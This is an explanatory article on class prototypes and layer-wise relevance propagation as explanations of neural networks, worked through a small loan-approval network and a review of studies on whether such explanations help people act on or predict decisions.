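# Class prototypes and relevance scores as explanations of deep networks, and why they give little guidance on what to change

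## What are class prototypes and relevance scores, and what would acting on them mean?

Class prototypes and relevance scores are two ways to explain a trained deep neural network. A class prototype is an artificial input that an optimisation procedure builds to produce a strong response from the network for one class. For a network that classifies photographs, it might be an image with the highest "boat" score the procedure can find. A relevance score is the share of the network's output, for a single prediction, that a method attributes to one feature of the input, such as a pixel of a photograph or a line of a loan application.

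It is less obvious what a person can do with a class prototype or a relevance score. Zhang, Solar-Lezama and Singh (2018) objected in *Interpreting Neural Network Judgments via Minimal, Stable, and Symbolic Corrections* that neither shows how to move a prediction from an unwanted class to a wanted one. Whether they are right depends a good deal on who is acting and what that person can change.

### A small loan network

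A classifier takes a list of numbers, its input features, and assigns the input to one of a fixed set of classes. A deep neural network does this in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. Here, that function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), defined as ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Training sets the weights, and the methods discussed here are applied after training, when the weights are fixed.

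The last layer outputs one number per class, called the class score. Most classifiers then convert the scores into probabilities, which doesn't change their order. The prediction is the class with the highest score.

The following loan network is a made-up example, small enough to check by hand. Its inputs are the number of accounts u, debt d and savings v, in arbitrary units. They cannot be negative, but they can be fractions, to keep the arithmetic simple. The applicant has u = 3, d = 1.5 and v = 0.

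| Quantity | Formula | Value for this applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden unit h1 | ReLU(u + 2v) | 3 |
| Hidden unit h2 | ReLU(u − 2) | 1 |
| Hidden unit h3 | ReLU(d) | 1.5 |
| Approval score | h1 − 2·h2 | 1 |
| Refusal score | h3 | 1.5 |

Refusal has the higher score, so the applicant does not get the loan. Accounts and savings both feed into h1, which counts towards approval. The unit h2 stays at zero until an applicant has more than two accounts, then counts against approval at double weight.

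The margin is the score of the wanted class minus the score of the class the network currently predicts. For this applicant it is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the prediction changes once the margin becomes positive. *Global Capacity Measures for Deep ReLU Networks via Path Sampling* (2019) also defines the margin as a difference in scores. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) instead uses the word for the distance from an input to the nearest point at which the prediction would change.

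Such points make up the decision boundary, which *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary* (2022) defines as the set of inputs at which two or more classes tie for the highest score. If the applicant keeps three accounts and no savings, the scores tie at a debt of 1, where both equal 1, so the boundary is 0.5 away along debt alone. If all three inputs can change at once, the shortest straight line to the boundary is only about 0.2 long. The gap in scores and the distance to the boundary are different quantities even in a network this small.

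The gradient of a score lists, for each input feature, the rate at which the score changes when that feature moves slightly and the others stay fixed. (Training also uses gradients, but those are rates with respect to the weights.) For this applicant, one more unit of u adds 1 to h1 and 1 to h2, and since h2 counts double against approval, the approval score changes at a rate of 1 − 2 = −1. The approval score rises at a rate of 2 with savings and does not change with debt. The refusal score rises at a rate of 1 with debt. The gradient of the margin is therefore −1 for accounts, −1 for debt and +2 for savings.

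These rates hold only near this input. Below two accounts, h2 is zero and the rate for accounts changes from −1 to +1. Any ReLU network is piecewise linear in this way, and its gradient at an input describes only the piece that contains that input.

### Interpreting a class and explaining one decision

Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, distinguish interpretation, which covers class prototypes, from explanation, which covers relevance scores. An interpretation maps an abstract concept, such as a class the network predicts, into a form that a person can make sense of, such as an image or a text. Positions in an abstract vector space and lists of undocumented input features do not qualify. An explanation is the collection of features that contributed to the decision on one given example. Both kinds of analysis are post hoc,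 since they start from a trained network, and both aim at what Montavon and colleagues call a functional understanding, an account of how outputs depend on inputs that leaves aside the network's inner workings.

Prototypes fall under interpretation. The top-layer unit that stands for "boat" cannot be viewed directly, so the analyst searches for an image that makes it respond strongly. This search is called activation maximisation. It usually uses gradient ascent, which repeatedly changes an input slightly in the direction that raises the response. In the loan network, a prototype of approval would be values of u, d and v that score high for approval. The search does not use the applicant with three accounts. One prototype stands for the whole class, although Montavon and colleagues point out that a class with several distinct forms may need several prototypes.

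Relevance scores are a form of explanation. For the applicant above, a relevance method could divide the approval score of 1 into shares for accounts, debt and savings that add up to 1. Another applicant would get different shares. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) calculates these shares by passing the score backwards through the network one layer at a time, keeping the total the same at every layer. For images, the result is usually a heatmap that shows the pixels with the largest shares in red.

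Relevance scoring is a kind of attribution, a term for any method that gives each feature a number for its share in, or influence on, a prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe attribution as distributing credit or blame for one prediction among the features. They distinguish this from a feature's causal effect, which is how the prediction would change if someone intervened on that feature from outside. They say that most attribution methods yield causal effects only under assumptions that researchers rarely state, and that confusing the two is one of the main sources of misreading in high-stakes settings. A refused applicant who reads a chart of relevance scores as a list of things to change makes a similar mistake.

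Montavon and colleagues also explain why they move from prototypes to relevance scores. An analyst interested in one particular input can add a penalty to the prototype search that grows with the distance from that input. If the penalty is heavy, the search returns to the input it started from, and the "prototype" carries no information. They conclude that it is better to ask which features of a single input make it representative of the class, and the rest of their tutorial deals with that question. With a lighter penalty, the search could find an input that resembles the applicant but that the network would approve. Zhang and colleagues asked for roughly this a year later, but the tutorial does not pursue it.

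Researchers do not use the terms "explanation" and "interpretation" consistently. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) uses "explanation" for the information a system gives about the cause of its output and "interpretation" for the understanding someone gains from it. In these terms, a prototype and a heatmap would both be explanations, and the interpretation would be what the reader understands from them.

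### The objection and the cases it is about

Zhang and colleagues write that showing people the sequence of operations that produced a decision about them gives them little to act on. They list input prototypes and relevance scores as the two main approaches to making networks more interpretable, but say that these provide no "direct actionable insights" into how to obtain the desired prediction. In discussing related work, they add that existing methods typically yield a single prototype or a set of relevant features, neither of which is a change to the input that would alter the outcome.

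The paper offers no extended argument for this objection, and the experiments in its main text measure its own alternative without showing users a prototype or a heatmap. The claim may well be correct, but the paper is better read as its source than as evidence for it.

Their alternative is a correction, a change to the input that makes the network give the wanted class, and most of the paper is about an algorithm for computing corrections. In the loan network, cutting the debt from 1.5 to 0.9 is a correction, because the approval score stays at 1 while the refusal score falls to 0.9. Not every correction is useful. They remark that it doesn't help a refused applicant to learn that a 65-year-old billionaire from Nebraska would have got the loan. A useful correction leaves the applicant recognisably the same person and changes only what they could plausibly change.

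Zhang and colleagues limit their case to what they call judgments, which are decisions between two classes where an algorithm passes or fails information that a user submits, and the user wants one of the two results. A rejected loan applicant cares very much about the reason, while an approved applicant does not much care, and the bank may not either as long as its lending makes money overall. Zhang and colleagues see the same asymmetry in college admissions, parole and hiring.

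The asymmetry is open to dispute. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, had already argued that people should receive explanations of positive and negative decisions alike. They say an explanation should help the person concerned understand the decision, contest it if it is adverse, and learn what to change for a better result in future. The first aim applies to someone who got the loan as much as to someone who did not. An explanation can also be useful after an approval. The applicant who has cut the debt to 0.9 now passes by 0.1, so a further loan of 0.2 would undo the approval, which seems worth knowing before taking it out. Zhang and colleagues' case is strongest for the third aim, because the person who needs a different outcome is the one who was turned down.

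### Three people who might act

Whether an explanation is actionable depends on who is acting. The person being judged can change some or all of the input but not the network. An engineer can change the network. An observer changes neither, but wants to predict what the network will do with a new input. The 2018 objection is about the person being judged, so an engineer who uses a heatmap to find a fault does not refute it. The same heatmap can be useless to an applicant and still help an engineer.

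Recourse is the established term for a person's ability to change a decision about them through changes within their own power. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) describes the aim of algorithmic recourse as finding changes that take little effort, that the person can realistically make, and that would lead to a favourable decision from a system that stays fixed. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) gives the example of Mario, a 38-year-old homeowner whose application for a renovation loan has been rejected. He might ask which factors led to the rejection, or how to improve his chances next time. An answer to the first question could be that he would have got the loan if his income had been $10,000 higher. An answer to the second has to be something he can do, such as extending his mortgage from 10 years to 20. Relevance scores seem to answer the first question,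 but the objection is that they don't answer the second.

Lenders do not always want to tell applicants how to get a better score. Tomsett and colleagues describe a loan scenario in which the applicant wants to know how to lower their risk score, while the lender worries that applicants who understand the system too well will game it. They see a use for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) among the system's operators rather than its applicants. The operators here are the lender's customer-facing staff, who enter the data and pass on the result.

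The engineer's purposes are closer to the ones the two families started with. Montavon and colleagues open their tutorial with the need to verify that a network's high accuracy comes from a proper representation of the problem and not from artefacts in the data, and they also mention scientific discovery. They don't aim to advise the people a network classifies, so one fair reply to Zhang and colleagues is that they fault these tools for failing at something the tools weren't meant to do. Explanations at the time also mostly served engineers in practice. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, interviewed roughly fifty people at about thirty organisations and found that explanations mostly went to machine-learning engineers, who used them to debug models before release. Attribution was by far the most common technique. None of the interviewees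 reported deploying methods that describe a model as a whole, which Bhatt and colleagues take to include prototypical samples. One deployment they list did produce counterfactual explanations (statements of what different input would have led to a different output) for a model dealing with access to Medicare, but these were also for engineers.

The two senses of "actionable" have since become more distinct. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, count interpretability research as actionable if its findings guide decisions outside interpretability, such as how to curate training data or edit a model's weights. They treat help for a person who wants a different outcome as a separate line of work that began in research on recourse and human–computer interaction. A method could therefore fully meet their standard without helping the refused applicant in Zhang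 and colleagues' example.

The observer may be an auditor, a loan officer, or anyone else who has to rely on the system but can't change it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats this as a separate goal from debugging, and tests it by whether people can use the explanation to predict what the model will do. The study in *Explanation Navigator* (2026) uses this kind of task. Participants see a chart of how much each factor contributed to the credit score of Alex, an applicant the system declined with a score of 31. They then judge whether they can tell from the chart alone which way the score would move if Alex had more loans and everything else stayed the same.

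Alex would need an answer to that question too, because choosing what to change requires predicting how the network will respond to the changed input. If an explanation doesn't let the observer predict that response, it won't let Alex predict it either. Unlike the observer, Alex also needs a way to search the possible changes for one that is within reach and large enough to bring the margin above zero.

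## How is a class prototype made, and what does it show?

Activation maximisation, the search that produces a class prototype, dates from 2009. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, credit it to Erhan and colleagues, who used it to visualise hidden layers of networks trained without labels. Simonyan and colleagues applied it to a network trained on ImageNet, a large set of photographs labelled with 1,000 classes. Because the network was trained with these labels, they knew which output unit stood for which class and could generate an image for any class.

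The prototypes discussed here come from a search after training, and the network does not use them. Researchers also use the word "prototype" for representations of image parts, such as a bird's beak, that a network learns in training and compares with each new image. *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues, 2022) examines networks of this second kind.

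### The search for an input

Montavon and colleagues write the problem as finding the input x that maximises

log p(class | x) − λ‖x‖²

The first term is the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the class for input x. In the second, ‖x‖² is the sum of the squares of the input features, and λ is a positive number the analyst chooses. This penalty favours inputs close to zero and stops the search from moving towards ever larger values.

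The usual way to solve the problem is gradient ascent. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients in training, can also compute how fast the response changes with each input feature. The algorithm multiplies these rates by a small step size, adds the result to the input, and repeats until the response stops improving or it reaches a fixed number of steps. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025), which restates the method, notes that the problem is in general non-convex. The response may therefore have several peaks, and the one gradient ascent finds may not be the highest.

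Whereas Montavon and colleagues use the log probability, Simonyan and colleagues maximised the class score. They chose the score because a class can get a high probability merely when the scores of all the other classes are low, and they wanted the search to concentrate on the class being visualised. They also tried maximising the probability and found the images less clear.

The loan network from the previous section is small enough that we can follow the search by hand. The search maximizes the approval score minus 0.1‖x‖², and we start it from the refused applicant, who has three accounts, a debt of 1.5 and no savings. The approval score's gradient is −1 for accounts, 0 for debt and +2 for savings. The penalty subtracts 0.2 times each feature's current value, which gives −1.6 for accounts, −0.3 for debt and +2 for savings. With a step size of 0.1, the next input has 2.84 accounts, a debt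 of 1.47 and savings of 0.2.

With further steps, the number of accounts falls to two, where the hidden unit h2 switches off and the rate changes sign, so the search settles there. Debt shrinks towards zero. Savings grow until the gain of 2 per unit equals the penalty of 0.2v per unit, at v = 10. The prototype of approval therefore has two accounts, no debt and savings of 10, with an approval score of 2 + 20 = 22. This objective has only one peak, so the search ends at the same point wherever it starts, and every applicant would get the same prototype.

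Some of these numbers owe more to the penalty than to the network, as other choices of objective make clear.

| Quantity maximised | Accounts | Debt | Savings | Approval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval score − 1·‖x‖² | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Approval score − 0.1·‖x‖² | 2 | 0 | 10 | 22 |
| Approval score − 0.01·‖x‖² | 2 | 0 | 100 | 202 |
| Log probability of approval − 0.1·‖x‖² | 0.46 | 0 | 0.92 | 2.3 |

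When the search maximises the score, the prototype's savings are always 1/λ. The network determines that more savings are better, but the analyst determines the amount by choosing λ. Without a penalty there would be no prototype, because the score rises with savings without limit. The two accounts come from the network and stay the same for any λ up to 0.25. In the first three rows, the prototype has no debt only because of the penalty, since the approval score does not depend on debt. An applicant who concluded from the prototype that low debt raises the approval score would be wrong, but less debt would still help, because debt raises the refusal score.

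The last row differs so much because probabilities level off. At savings of 0.92 the network already gives approval a probability of about 91%, and higher savings would add more to the penalty than to the probability. This levelling off can also stall the search altogether. In *GAN-based Generation and Automatic Selection of Explanations for Neural Networks*, Mishra, Stoller and colleagues (2019) made prototypes for a network that detects singing in music. The predicted probability reached 0 or 1 after very few steps and the gradient vanished, so they had to maximise instead the value that the network converts into a probability.

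### Why the images look unnatural

If images are prepared so that zero is the average colour, the penalty pulls every pixel towards that average. Montavon and colleagues describe the resulting prototypes as mostly grey, with a few edges and patches of colour in strategic places. The network responds strongly to these images, but they don't look much like photographs. Simonyan and colleagues started from an all-zero image and added the average training image at the end. Their pictures often combine several aspects of a class.

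Prototypes look stranger when the optimisation is less constrained, because most arrangements of pixels look nothing like a photograph, and a network trained on photographs can still respond strongly to some of them. *Probing the Probes* (2025), a study of how networks represent concepts, reports that naive optimisation often produces fine, high-frequency patterns similar to those in adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network misclassify them.

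Researchers have tried many ways to keep the search near natural-looking images. Some blur the image between steps. Others add a penalty on total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels, which discourages speckle. A third remedy is to shift, rotate or rescale the image at random after each step, so that a pattern survives only if it still excites the network when slightly moved. A method that Olah and colleagues published in 2017 relies on such random transformations and has become the usual reference point. *Probing the Probes* adopts it, and so does *Investigation of cardinality classification for bacterial colony counting using explainable artificial intelligence* (2026), which runs the search for 512 steps with a step size of 0.05. *SALVE* (2025) combines random transformations with penalties on large pixel values and total variation. It also changes the target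 of the search, from single units to features that a sparse autoencoder finds in the network. (A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses the activity of a layer as a small number of active features.)

All of these remedies add assumptions about what an image should look like. A prototype may be smooth because the network responds to smooth shapes or because the analyst penalised rough ones, and we can't tell which from the picture alone.

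### A model of the data in place of the penalty

A more principled remedy is to say which inputs are likely. Montavon and colleagues replace the penalty with the logarithm of a density model p(x), which they call an "expert", and maximise

log p(class | x) + log p(x)

The prototype maximizes p(class | x) times p(x), which by Bayes' rule equals p(x | class) times p(class). Since p(class) does not depend on x, the prototype is the most likely input for the class, to the extent that the classifier and the density model are accurate.

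Suppose the loan network's past applicants average 2 on each of the three inputs, and each input independently follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Adding the log density to the approval score gives a prototype with two accounts, a debt of 2 and savings of 4. This customer is much more believable than the one with savings of 10. Debt now stays at its average because moving it would not raise the approval score.

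If the standard deviation is only 0.1, the same calculation gives savings of 2.02, with the other two inputs at their averages. The prototype is now almost exactly the average applicant, so it looks realistic but contains almost no information about the network.

Montavon and colleagues describe this as a trade-off. If the density model is weak or absent, the search mostly maximises the classifier's response and may end far from any real data. If the density model fits some set of data too closely, the search mostly maximises the density, and the prototype can hide interesting failures of the classifier. The loan network has such a failure, because its approval score rises by 2 for every unit of savings without limit. An applicant with two accounts and savings of 10 would still get the loan with a debt of 21. The unrealistic prototype's score of 22 could lead a reader to ask why the score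 is so high, while the prototype with savings of 2.02 gives no reason to suspect a problem.

How strong the density model should be depends on the purpose. Montavon and colleagues recommend erring on the weak side when checking a network for faults, perhaps with a density model that only favours natural colours. When the aim is to learn about a class that the network already predicts correctly, they consider a weak density model riskier than a strong one, because the resulting prototype would not be representative of the class. An analyst who doesn't yet know whether the network is right about a class has no obvious strength to choose.

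### Searching through a generator

Density models for photographs are hard to train and hard to maximise. A generator avoids the need for one. It is a network that turns a short list of numbers, called a code, into an image, and training makes its images resemble real ones. The analyst searches for the code z that maximises

log p(class | g(z)) − λ‖z‖²

where g(z) is the image that the generator produces from z. The image from the best code is the prototype. The penalty now favours probable codes where it used to favour grey pixels, although Montavon and colleagues warn that a probable code does not always give a probable image. They compared three approaches on a network that reads handwritten digits: a penalty on the distance from the average digit of the class, a density model, and a generator. The network classified all the prototypes with full certainty, but only the density model and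 the generator gave sharp, realistic digits.

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a generator trained to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from codes, which were patterns of activity in a late hidden layer of the image classifier CaffeNet. They kept each number in the code within a range typical of real images, which improved the pictures substantially. The results look almost like photographs.

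Because the images are so realistic, they might show what the generator tends to draw rather than what the classifier has learned. To test this, the researchers trained three new classifiers, each on 1,000 classes of ordinary photographs and 1,000 classes of altered ones. They cut the altered photographs into quarters and reassembled them in random order for the first classifier, swapped the colour channels for the second, and blurred the images for the third. The same generator then produced coherent, naturally coloured, sharp pictures for the ordinary classes, and cut-up objects, swapped colours and washed-out details for the altered ones. This difference shows that the images depend at least partly on what the classifier has learned.

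The experiment is good evidence that generator-based prototypes respond to large differences in what a network has learned, but weaker evidence that they respond to small ones. Nguyen and colleagues judged the images by eye and chose the search settings that gave the best-looking pictures. They also found no correlation between how strongly a unit responded to an image and how recognisable the image was. Picture quality fell when they used the same generator on classifiers built differently from CaffeNet, so a blurry prototype may reflect a mismatch between two networks rather than a poorly learned class.

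They also found pairs of classes with almost indistinguishable prototypes, such as the Indian and the African elephant. The search had maximised the class score, and a picture of an elephant scores highly for both classes. When they instead maximised the probability, which also depends on the scores of rival classes, they got distinct patterns for the two elephants but could not yet fully interpret them. Debt in the loan network is a smaller example of the same problem, because it separates approval from refusal without affecting the approval score.

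Mishra and colleagues give figures for the trade-off between response and realism in their work on singing. They first trained a generator on pop music to produce spectrograms, which show the energy at each pitch over time. They then tried 27 combinations of penalty weight, step size and number of steps, and ranked them by how closely the classifier's responses to the generated clips matched its responses to the 50 real clips that drew its strongest responses. The worst combination produced responses as high as 78, but its spectrograms were sparse and had energies far above those of real music. With the best combination, the search changed the generator's initial output only slightly and raised the responses to four examples from between −3.5 and 1.6 to between 3.0 and 6.1.

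The best and worst combinations had the same penalty weight, but the best took 100 steps of size 0.01 and the worst took 1,000 steps of size 0.1. Stopping early evidently restrains the search too, although it is not part of the written objective. The clips from the best setting have strong harmonics, little energy below the range of the human voice and few drum hits, as one would expect of singing. Mishra and colleagues confirmed this in initial listening tests and left a larger test for later.

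### Classes that need several prototypes

A classifier's "grocery store" unit has to respond both to rows of vegetables and to a shopfront seen from the car park. A single search may mix the two, producing an image that looks like vegetables in one part and a shopfront in another. Starting the search from different random images may not help, because Erhan and colleagues found that this usually led to the same final image.

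Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, use the training data to choose starting points for activation maximisation. They record the network's activity in a late hidden layer for each of the roughly 1,300 training images of a class, then group images with similar activity into ten clusters. For each cluster, they average the 15 images nearest to its centre and start from that blurred average. For "bell pepper" this produces single red peppers, groups of red peppers and green peppers on the plant. For "movie theater" it produces both the seats inside and the façade at night.

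Some of the grocery-store prototypes scored higher for another class than for their own. The network labelled one "custard apple" and another "fig", with "grocery store" in second place. Real training photographs of the class are similarly ambiguous, since many of them just show fruit. The method can also produce such prototypes because maximising one class score subject to a restraint does not guarantee that this score ends up the highest.

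The variety of the training data also explains why some prototypes show a whole object and others only a texture. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that their generator produced complete table lamps, but only fragments or odd viewpoints for other classes. They found that 31% of the training images of table lamps and 49% of those of bramblings (a kind of finch) showed the object in a standard view, compared with only 2% for school buses and 3% for tabby cats. When they moved the standard views of five such classes into separate classes and trained a new network, the new classes produced prototypes of whole objects. An engineer who saw a formless tabby cat could easily suspect that the network had learned only fur, when the cause may be that few training images show cats in a standard view.

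### Whether people can predict the network's response

A prototype should help people predict how the network responds to inputs they haven't seen. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested this with ten participants in one experiment and 23 in another. They generated images for Inception V1, an ImageNet classifier, using the 2017 method of Olah and colleagues. Each set of images represented one feature map, the output of one filter in a hidden layer, rather than a class. Participants saw images that activated the feature map strongly and others that activated it very little, then predicted which of two new photographs would activate it more.

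Participants in the first experiment chose correctly 82% of the time with generated images, where guessing would give 50%. They reached 92% with real photographs that activated the same feature map, and with these they also answered about 3.7 seconds faster and felt more confident. Their accuracy without any reference images was close to chance, so the generated images helped, but less than photographs, which needed no optimisation. Experience with such networks made no significant difference, nor did choosing feature maps with a reputation for being easy to interpret. The gap was wider in the second experiment, where accuracy was 72% with generated images and 91% with photographs.

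The comparison may favour photographs, because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues argue that this is the relevant test because people want explanations of how networks handle natural inputs. They chose test images that produced extreme responses to make the task as easy as possible, and they acknowledge that accuracy could be lower with less extreme images.

A harder task is closer to the refused applicant's problem because it requires predicting the effect of a change. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) showed 323 crowd workers a photograph that strongly excites a unit. The workers also saw two copies of the photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and had to say which copy would excite the unit more. Defenders of generated images had claimed that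 such images have an advantage in this sort of task. For example, dog eyes and dog faces occur together in photographs, but a generated image might isolate the one that excites the unit.

Seeing the images that most excite a unit improved workers' predictions about a specific change by roughly seven percentage points, from 60% correct without reference images to about 67% with generated ones. Workers did about equally well, at 66% to 67%, with photographs, a mixture of photographs and generated images, or photographs blurred everywhere except the important patch. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is less hidden, which requires no knowledge of the unit, scored 63%. Two of the researchers also did the task and were only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the workers.

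Photographs were also more helpful than generated images for networks other than Inception V1, the one for which researchers had tuned the method. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the first kind of task on nine image classifiers, with more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people, and found this result for every network. One of the nine was a version of the ResNet-50 classifier trained to withstand small adversarial changes, so the search should find fewer meaningless patterns in it. Generated images were significantly more useful for this version than for the ordinary ResNet-50, but still far less useful than photographs. Generated images also tended to be less helpful for networks with higher accuracy.

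These studies are about hidden units, so their results may not fully apply to class prototypes. A class output already has a name, and anyone who knows that a unit stands for "boat" can pick out a photograph of a boat without seeing a prototype. A class prototype is therefore useful only if it shows something the name doesn't, which it may sometimes do. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a photograph of a lawn mower on grass doesn't show whether the grass affects the network's response. If a search for the highest "lawn mower" response adds grass to the picture, that is some evidence that it does. None of the three studies measured how often people learn such things from class prototypes.

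### Different networks with the same prototype

Even a perfect search finds only a peak, and networks that share a peak can differ everywhere else. Suppose the bank builds a second loan network that adds one more hidden unit, h4 = ReLU(1 − v), to the approval score, which gives a bonus to people with savings below 1. The refused applicant now has an approval score of 2 and gets the loan. The new unit is zero at the old approval prototype, and below savings of 1 the score still rises with savings, though more slowly, so the search again ends at two accounts, no debt and savings of 10, with a score of 22. With the same penalty, the refusal prototype in both networks is a debt of 5 and nothing else. Someone who saw all the prototypes could not tell which network would approve this applicant.

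Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, prove limits on how well prototypes can predict a function's other values. They consider a user who knows the function's prototypes, meaning the inputs at which it reaches its maximum and minimum, and its values there. If the user guesses the midpoint of those two values for any new input, the error is never more than half the range. For neural networks in general, no method that uses the prototypes can guarantee a smaller error. The user can't even be sure whether the value at a new input is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Knowing that the function is piecewise linear, as ReLU networks are, does not change this. Prediction becomes reliable only under very strong assumptions, for example that the function is constant or is a straight line in a single input variable.

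The theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that some other network with the same prototypes behaves differently, but not that training would ever produce that network. Geirhos and colleagues did build such networks, by adding a small circuit to Inception V1. A detector in the circuit distinguishes natural images from the synthetic images that arise during a search. The circuit passes on the original class response for natural images but substitutes a different unit's response for synthetic ones, so a search on the "feather" unit, for example, yields a picture of a doughnut. They could also shuffle the prototypes of the whole last layer, or make them display the Mona Lisa. The detector was right 99.49% of the time, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

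A second technique needs no detector. Generated images usually activate units much more strongly than photographs do, so a unit with a high enough threshold stays inactive for all photographs but determines the result of the search. In a layer of ResNet-50, this gave all 512 units nearly identical prototypes without changing the network's accuracy. Both techniques require someone to tamper with the network, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that this may rarely happen in practice. However, a company with something to hide could alter the network before giving it to an outside auditor. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that prototypes are not a reliable auditing tool for anyone who did not train the model.

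Their third test, which bears most directly on class prototypes, uses an unaltered Inception V1. If a prototype of "cat" shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same hidden units as photographs of cats. They compared the activity in each layer, on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. Throughout the first two thirds of the layers, prototypes were about as similar to photographs of their own class as to photographs of unrelated ones. The similarity rose only in the last third. The network therefore produces a high "cat" score for the prototype largely through different processing from the processing it uses for a photograph of a cat. The test covers only one network and one method of generating prototypes. It would be useful to test generator-based prototypes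 too, since they look much more like photographs.

### What defenders can still claim

Prototypes are most useful when they suggest something that an engineer can check on real data. Nguyen and colleagues made synthetic videos as prototypes for a network that classifies human activities, and noticed that the frames did not follow each other smoothly. This suggested that the order of frames hardly affected the network. When they shuffled the frames of a real video, the classification did not change substantially. Because the evidence comes from the shuffled video, the conclusion holds even if prototypes are often misleading.

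Geirhos and colleagues similarly regard prototypes as useful for exploring a network but not for confirming a claim about it. They advise combining prototypes with other methods, including real examples from the dataset, but note that other researchers have shown how to manipulate those examples too. They suggest that prototypes might be improved either by abandoning the search for a maximum or by building networks with a structure simple enough for a maximum to be informative.

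Recent applied work often combines methods. The 2026 study of bacterial colonies uses generated images alongside maps that highlight the influential regions of actual photographs. *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026) examines networks that classify patches of tissue under the microscope, one with 9 classes and one with 11. It generates a prototype for each class by maximising the class score, and builds activation atlases, which are maps of images reconstructed from the network's internal activity. Each cell of an atlas records the true classes of the real tissue patches behind it, so a pathologist can compare the synthetic image with the cases it is supposed to represent.

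## How does relevance propagation divide a prediction among the input features?

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* to show experts which pixels of an image count for a class and which count against it. They define LRP by a set of constraints that many rules satisfy, and these rules can give the same feature relevance scores of opposite sign. For the refused loan applicant, the three accounts have a relevance of +1 for approval under one common rule and −3 under another.

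### Shares and conservation

The calculation starts at the output, where the unit for the chosen class has a relevance equal to its score. Each unit then passes its relevance down to the units that feed into it, until all of it reaches the inputs. If R_i←j is the share that unit j passes down to unit i, the relevance of unit i is the sum of the shares it receives:

R_i = Σ_j R_i←j

Each unit must also pass on exactly as much as it has:

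Σ_i R_i←j = R_j

This second condition is called conservation. If it holds at every unit, the total relevance is the same in every layer, and the relevances of the input features add up to the class score. Montavon and colleagues compare this to an electrical circuit, where the current entering a node equals the current leaving it.

Conservation alone is a weak requirement. Bach and colleagues give the example of dividing a linear classifier's score among the features in proportion to the absolute size of each feature's term. The relevances add up to the score, but they all have the same sign as the score, so no feature can count against the prediction. Bach and colleagues therefore also want positive relevance to mean evidence for the class and negative relevance to mean evidence against it.

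### The basic rule

The sum z_j that unit j computes consists of the products z_ij = a_i·w_ij, where a_i is the output of unit i and w_ij is the weight between them, and a constant b_j, its bias. The basic rule divides relevance in the same proportions:

R_i←j = (z_ij / z_j) · R_j

The applicant's refusal score of 1.5 comes entirely from debt, so debt gets 1.5 and the other features get nothing.

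The approval score of 1 is the sum of 3 from h1 and −2 from h2, so h1 gets a relevance of 3 and h2 gets −2. All of h1's activity comes from accounts, because savings are zero, so accounts receive all of h1's relevance of 3. The input to h2 is 1, the sum of 3 from accounts and −2 from the bias. Accounts therefore receive (3/1) × (−2) = −6 from h2, and the bias receives (−2/1) × (−2) = +4. In total, accounts have a relevance of −3, savings 0 and the bias +4, which add up to the approval score of 1.

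The features alone add up to −3, since the bias is not a feature. Bach and colleagues note that the shares a unit passes to its inputs add up to R_j(1 − b_j/z_j), which for h2 is three times its relevance. They suggest redistributing the bias's part among the inputs if necessary. Accounts are the only input to h2, so redistributing this one bias would add 4 to their relevance and change it from −3 to +1.

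Bach and colleagues applied the basic rule to a network that classifies handwritten digits with 98.25% accuracy. For an image of a 2, the lower part of the digit has positive relevance for both "two" and "six". The upper arc, which a 6 doesn't have, has strongly negative relevance for "six" and makes that score negative overall. A heatmap can give some idea of why another class scored lower.

### When the basic rule equals gradient times input

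Near this applicant, the approval score is 4 − u + 2v, where u is the number of accounts and v is savings. The basic rule returned the terms of this formula: −3 from accounts, 0 from savings, and the constant 4.

The same thing happens in every ReLU network when z_j includes the bias. An active ReLU unit has an output equal to z_j, so the z_j in the rule's denominator cancels against it. What remains is the product of weights that backpropagation uses to compute the gradient, times the value of the input feature:

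R_i = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i

Here f is the class score and x_i is the value of feature i. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, credit this observation to Shrikumar and colleagues in 2016. The equality fails for smooth activation functions such as the hyperbolic tangent, because the ratio of a unit's output to z_j differs from the slope. It also fails if the rule leaves biases out of z_j. In a ReLU network without biases, these products add up to the class score.

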